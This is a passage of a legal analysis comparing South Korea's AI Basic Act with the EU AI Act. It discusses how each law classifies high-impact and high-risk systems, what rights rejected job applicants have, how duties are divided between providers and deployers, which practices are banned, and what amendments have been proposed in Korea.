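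Higher fines would do little for the victims, because the money goes to the state. Under Article 3(2), affected persons, including rejected applicants, should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind an AI's final result, as far as technically and reasonably possible. But this is one of the Act's basic principles, and Article 43 sets no fine for ignoring it. The Act contains no right to a review or to compensation. The compensation plan in the standards is for users, in this case the employer.

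Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act fills part of the gap by letting people refuse a fully automated decision, or ask for an explanation, if it significantly affects their rights or duties. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (Yang Seung-yeop, 2025) also points to this privacy law as the source of people's rights over AI, and describes the AI Basic Act as a mix of European and American approaches that leans towards promoting industry. An applicant rejected by AI-Career could probably use Article 37-2. But if a manager had approved the rejection with a click, the employer could argue that the decision was not fully automated, and the applicant might lose these rights.

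### Proposals for new rights

A separate bill on citizens' rights and AI in public services would go further. Twelve lawmakers led by Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party introduced it on 2 September 2026. ZDNet Korea's *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의* (2026) reports that the bill would let people demand an explanation of an AI judgment, object to it, have it reviewed and seek a remedy for harm. A new subcommittee would investigate violations and order corrections.

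The bill covers fields such as finance and labour, but its sponsors present it as a special law on public services and citizens' rights, so it is unclear how much it would help someone rejected by a private employer.

The other proposal comes from the Korea Media Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and online services. The Electronic Times's *방미통위 'AI 이용자보호법' 제정 추진* (2026) reports that commissioner Ryu Shin-hwan announced plans on 11 September for a law to protect users of online AI services. The law would include rights to refuse the use of AI and to demand an explanation. If it defined "user" as the AI Basic Act does, these rights would belong to an employer that buys a hiring tool, not to the job applicants the tool assesses.

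In September, Cha's proposal was a newly introduced bill and the commission's was still a plan. Cha's is more promising for victims because it includes a review and a remedy as well as an explanation. With only an explanation, an applicant can learn that the system misheard an interview answer, but the employer would not have to reconsider.

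## How the category differs from the EU's high-risk tier

South Korea modelled much of its Act on the EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The EU law has a tier called "high-risk AI", made up of systems that must meet detailed requirements before companies may sell them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended that law in July 2026, mostly to simplify it and give companies more time to comply.

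### Two routes into the EU's tier

Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its intended use.

The product route covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if that kind of product needs a third-party safety check. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an EU Council announcement, mentions medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft. The Omnibus narrowed this route by excluding AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient, unless its failure would endanger people. Software that shortens the wait for a lift would probably fall outside the tier, unlike software that controls the lift's brakes. The Omnibus also stopped the Act from applying directly to machinery, and the European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery rules.

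The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and vocational training, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The entries are fairly specific. The employment entry, for example, includes AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates.

The provider, usually the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, can claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if an Annex III system poses no significant risk. The system must do at least one of the following:

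- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past human decisions without replacing the human assessment
- prepare the ground for a human assessment

Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance company's guide, stresses that a system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption from the EU's high-risk tier. Companies have had little settled guidance on classification. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's note, describes the Commission's classification guidelines as a draft in July 2026.

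A provider that claims the exemption must write down its assessment before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reported that negotiators had restored this registration duty. The European Union kept the duty in the final text but shortened the form, and providers no longer have to summarize their reasons on it. Authorities can still request the full assessment.

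Under the EU's AI Act, a system listed in Annex III is high-risk unless its provider can justify an exemption, whereas a system in an area listed in the Korean law is high-impact only if its effects could be serious enough. Under the Korean law, an operator that decides its system falls below that threshold does not have to tell anyone.

### Uses that only one law lists

The Korean and EU lists both include hiring, credit, public benefits, schools, energy and water. Only the EU list has separate entries for emotion recognition, migration, courts and elections. It also covers universities and vocational training.

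Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists AI that sets prices for life and health insurance, and AI that allocates work based on people's behaviour or personal traits. South Korea's Act doesn't list either use, so a Korean insurer or delivery platform must work out whether the Act's general phrase about rights and obligations covers its system.

South Korea's list includes nuclear materials and facilities. The EU's Annex III does not mention them, although its entry on electricity supply could cover a safety system at a nuclear power station. South Korea's list also includes vehicles directly, whereas the EU mostly leaves AI in cars and aircraft to the laws on those products, which will incorporate similar requirements.

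The Korean list may be narrower in practice than on paper. Park summarises the classification guidelines of 22 January 2026 as covering "fully automated hiring" and largely excluding systems that leave the decision to a person. Neither Article 2(4) nor Annex III makes full automation a condition.

Both laws include ways to avoid duplicating requirements that companies already meet under other laws. According to Park, the Korean decree exempts digital medical products, nuclear power facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships from some or all of the safety measures if they comply with the laws specific to them. In the EU, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which high-risk requirements it will limit because a product law already gives equal protection.

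### Main differences and dates

| | South Korea | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Listed area and potential for serious effects | Safety role in a regulated product, or a listed use without an exemption |
| Regulated parties | Developing and utilizing operators | Providers, deployers, importers and distributors |
| Checks before sale | Operator's own review, with optional confirmation by the ministry | Conformity assessment |
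| Registration | None | EU database for most listed uses, including exempt systems |
| Impact assessment | Operators should try to do one | Compulsory for public bodies and some private deployers |
| Maximum penalty | KRW 30 million (about US$20,000) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; €35 million or 7% for banned practices |
| Duties apply from | 22 January 2026, with fines suspended until at least 22 January 2027 | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |

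The EU limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized firms. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), another law firm's note, the Omnibus extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized group. A large company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million for breaching the EU's high-risk duties, while the Korean limit does not change with turnover. EU AI Act Risk Classifier's *Methodology* gives the EU figures for banned practices.

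The EU's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for products. EU lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Cuatrecasas, the Commission wanted the start date to depend on its finding that the standards were available, but the Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

South Korea's duties therefore applied more than 22 months before the EU's equivalent duties for hiring or credit software. Park points out that the ministry still plans to change its impact assessment guidelines once the EU publishes a template for its own assessments, and asks why the ministry wanted to enforce an unfinished system first. The grace period partly answers this, since companies can prepare with little risk of a fine, but they may have to redo some of the work.

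### A ranking tool under the EU rules

Suppose a software company sells a private employer a tool that scores and ranks job applicants. The tool is in Annex III, and it is high-risk whether a manager studies the applications or simply approves the ranking. The exemption for systems that only prepare a decision would almost certainly not apply, because it excludes profiling, and scoring people from their personal data to predict their job performance is profiling.

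The supplier, as the provider, must manage risks, examine its training data for bias, write technical documentation, keep automatic logs, make human oversight possible, and test the tool's accuracy and security. It must then carry out a conformity assessment (a formal check that the tool meets these requirements), sign a declaration, add the CE mark, and register the tool.

South Korea has no equivalent of the EU's conformity assessment. Under Article 30 of its Act, operators of high-impact AI are only expected to try to get their systems certified. For hiring software, the difference is smaller than it sounds, because the EU lets the supplier do the assessment itself. Among the EU's listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems may need to be assessed by an outside body. But the supplier must still sign a declaration that its tool complies with the EU's rules, and is responsible if the declaration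 is wrong.

The employer is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. It must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor it and tell applicants that the tool is being used. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain what part the tool played and the main elements of the decision. A private employer usually doesn't have to assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights. That duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that assess credit or price life and health insurance.

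The high-risk rules won't apply to a tool that the supplier starts selling before 2 December 2027, unless the supplier significantly changes its design afterwards. Cuatrecasas notes that new copies of the same model are exempt too. A supplier could therefore sell an old ranking tool to private employers for years without meeting any of these requirements, whereas the providers and deployers of tools for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

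### Banned practices

The EU AI Act bans ten practices, while the Korean Act bans none. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025, including those on social scoring, building face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures, and most uses of emotion recognition at work or school. The EU later added two more, which apply from 2 December 2026, on AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material.

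The Korean civil society groups consider bans essential to protecting fundamental rights. Risk plans and records make sense for a system that is acceptable if a company takes enough care, but they do little about a system whose purpose is harmful. A company could document every step of scraping millions of faces and still violate those people's privacy. Its database might not count as high-impact in South Korea, where the biometric entry covers only criminal investigations and arrests.

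Park prefers a lighter law because AI causes different harms in different fields, so a single set of rules tends to regulate too much and duplicate existing law. A hiring tool needs fairness standards and a power grid needs safety standards, but a general law can impose both kinds of standards on each. Other statutes can deal with the worst abuses, and Korean criminal law already punishes people who make sexual deepfakes. Park also reports that the government weighed the views of American technology companies carefully, partly to avoid a trade dispute with the United States.

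Park also cites a worldwide move towards lighter regulation, including the proposal that became the Omnibus. That is weak evidence against bans, because the same EU law that postponed the high-risk duties also added two bans. Bans do need careful drafting, since the new one on intimate images can apply to a general image generator that was never meant to produce them, if it lacks reasonable safeguards. But a short list of bans would put very little burden on most Korean companies, and South Korea could ban social scoring while keeping light duties for hiring software.

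### Whom each law protects

Park's main criticism is about who has to protect whom. The EU AI Act gives providers and deployers separate duties and is meant to protect the people AI affects. The Korean Act has a single class of operators, who mostly have to protect users. Park concludes that only the impact assessment protects affected persons.

Articles 31, 34 and 35 of the AI Basic Act do not divide the duties between developing and utilizing operators. Only the advance notice and the user protection plan are specifically for users. Article 34 also requires risk management and human oversight for safety and trustworthiness in general, which can also benefit other people affected by the AI. For example, if a supplier removes a bias from its hiring tool to meet those duties, job applicants benefit, although the Act does not entitle them to a notice or give them a claim they can enforce.

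The ministry's guidelines treat many deployers as users. They exclude a company from the category of utilizing operators if it uses AI internally to develop its own products or services, or if it provides only the results of AI. Park thinks the courts should reject this reading because the definition of a utilizing operator describes a business that provides products or services "by use of" another company's AI, which sounds like a deployer, and because lawmakers modeled the Act on the EU law.

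The wording is less clear than Park suggests. A utilizing operator must also provide an AI product or service, and an employer that rejects an applicant hardly does that. A hospital that diagnoses patients with AI is a harder case, because the patients receive a service that depends on AI. Hwawoo lawyer Lee Kwang-wook gives two easier examples in an August 2026 column presented by 정. A shop that builds an outside language model into its customer chatbot is a utilizing operator, but a company doesn't become one merely because its staff use AI to summarise internal documents.

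The ministry excluded deployers to avoid burdening every industry. Almost any company can use AI to hire people, so including deployers would have turned thousands of ordinary employers into regulated AI businesses. The ministry also describes its approach as the minimum necessary regulation. Avoiding unnecessary burdens is a good reason to spare a small firm that buys a finished tool, but it is much less convincing for a hospital group or a large employer that has its own lawyers and decides how its staff use the system.

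Park argues that a software supplier therefore has to protect a customer that may be more powerful and have more control over the system. The duty guidelines call for efforts to compensate users after an incident, which contracts can already cover. Under the guidelines, developers should also monitor systems in use, and are advised to consider affected persons' opinions two to four times a year, although many developers never meet those people. The developer of a model that anyone can download may not know who its customers are.

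Resellers have a similar problem. In the EU, a distributor mainly has to check that a system carries the CE mark, avoid selling systems that break the rules, and help correct faults. A Korean start-up that resells a hiring tool has many of the duties of a deployer, and is expected to try to assess the tool's effects on applicants it will never deal with. Park calls these "imaginary assessments".

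This part of the argument is persuasive, because the employer decides whether a manager reads the applications or copies the ranking, and the supplier can do little about it. But applicants get somewhat more protection than Park's summary implies, because the guidelines recommend that suppliers consider affected people who are not the users. Park objects that the Act provides no basis for this recommendation. That may be correct, but if the ministry dropped it without amending the Act, applicants would have even less protection.

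The EU has a clearer and stronger rule than South Korea on who becomes responsible when a company changes a system substantially. In the EU, the company that makes the change becomes the provider. The original provider must give it documentation, information about known weaknesses and technical access, unless the original provider had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. In South Korea, the original developer only has to try to cooperate. Park also says that the Korean rules do not explain who becomes responsible, but this is an overstatement, because the duty guidelines have a rule for companies that build on general-purpose models.

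### Item 34 and the proposed changes

The presidential AI council adopted much of this criticism in Item 34 of its national AI Action Plan, finalised on 25 February 2026. Park helped shape Item 34, so it is not independent support for the argument, but it does make the argument official policy. The council found that the Act's regulatory provisions lacked clarity, fairness, enforceability and consistency with international practice. It had considered postponing the Act, and called amending it after it took effect the second-best option.

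The council told the ministry to amend the Act in order to:

- protect affected persons instead of users
- divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers
- clarify how far developers are responsible for what others do with their AI
- improve the transparency rules

It also asked the ministry to revise the decree and guidelines to exclude general-purpose models from the high-impact category, identify who is responsible after a major change to a system, reduce the burden on utilizing operators and remove requirements that are technically impossible to meet.

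The ministry has formed a task force to amend the Act and could make some of the smaller changes in the guidelines it is now rewriting. The main changes had not happened by August 2026. The amendments that took effect on 21 July strengthened measures to promote AI, such as its adoption by public bodies, and Lee Kwang-wook's August column still describes the same two kinds of operator.

Park would go further than Item 34. Deployers would have to tell affected people about the AI and take over impact assessments, perhaps starting with public bodies. The Act would drop most duties that apply while a system is in use, such as real-time human oversight, and laws for each field would protect people instead. A job applicant would then learn about the AI, but a private employer would have no duty under the Act to oversee it, and the existing privacy right covers only fully automated decisions. Matching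 the EU's protection for applicants would therefore require a stronger employment or privacy law.

Public bodies will have to act sooner, because a separate law on AI and data in public administration requires those that deploy AI to carry out impact assessments from 28 February 2027. The EU may still influence the outcome for private companies. Choi Kyoung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, expects that the government may consult the EU's detailed criteria when it amends the high-impact provisions, as 이 and 남 (2026) report in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*. The most useful provision to borrow would be the deployer's duty to tell people about the AI and explain its part in a decision, because an employer can do both without knowing how the model works.
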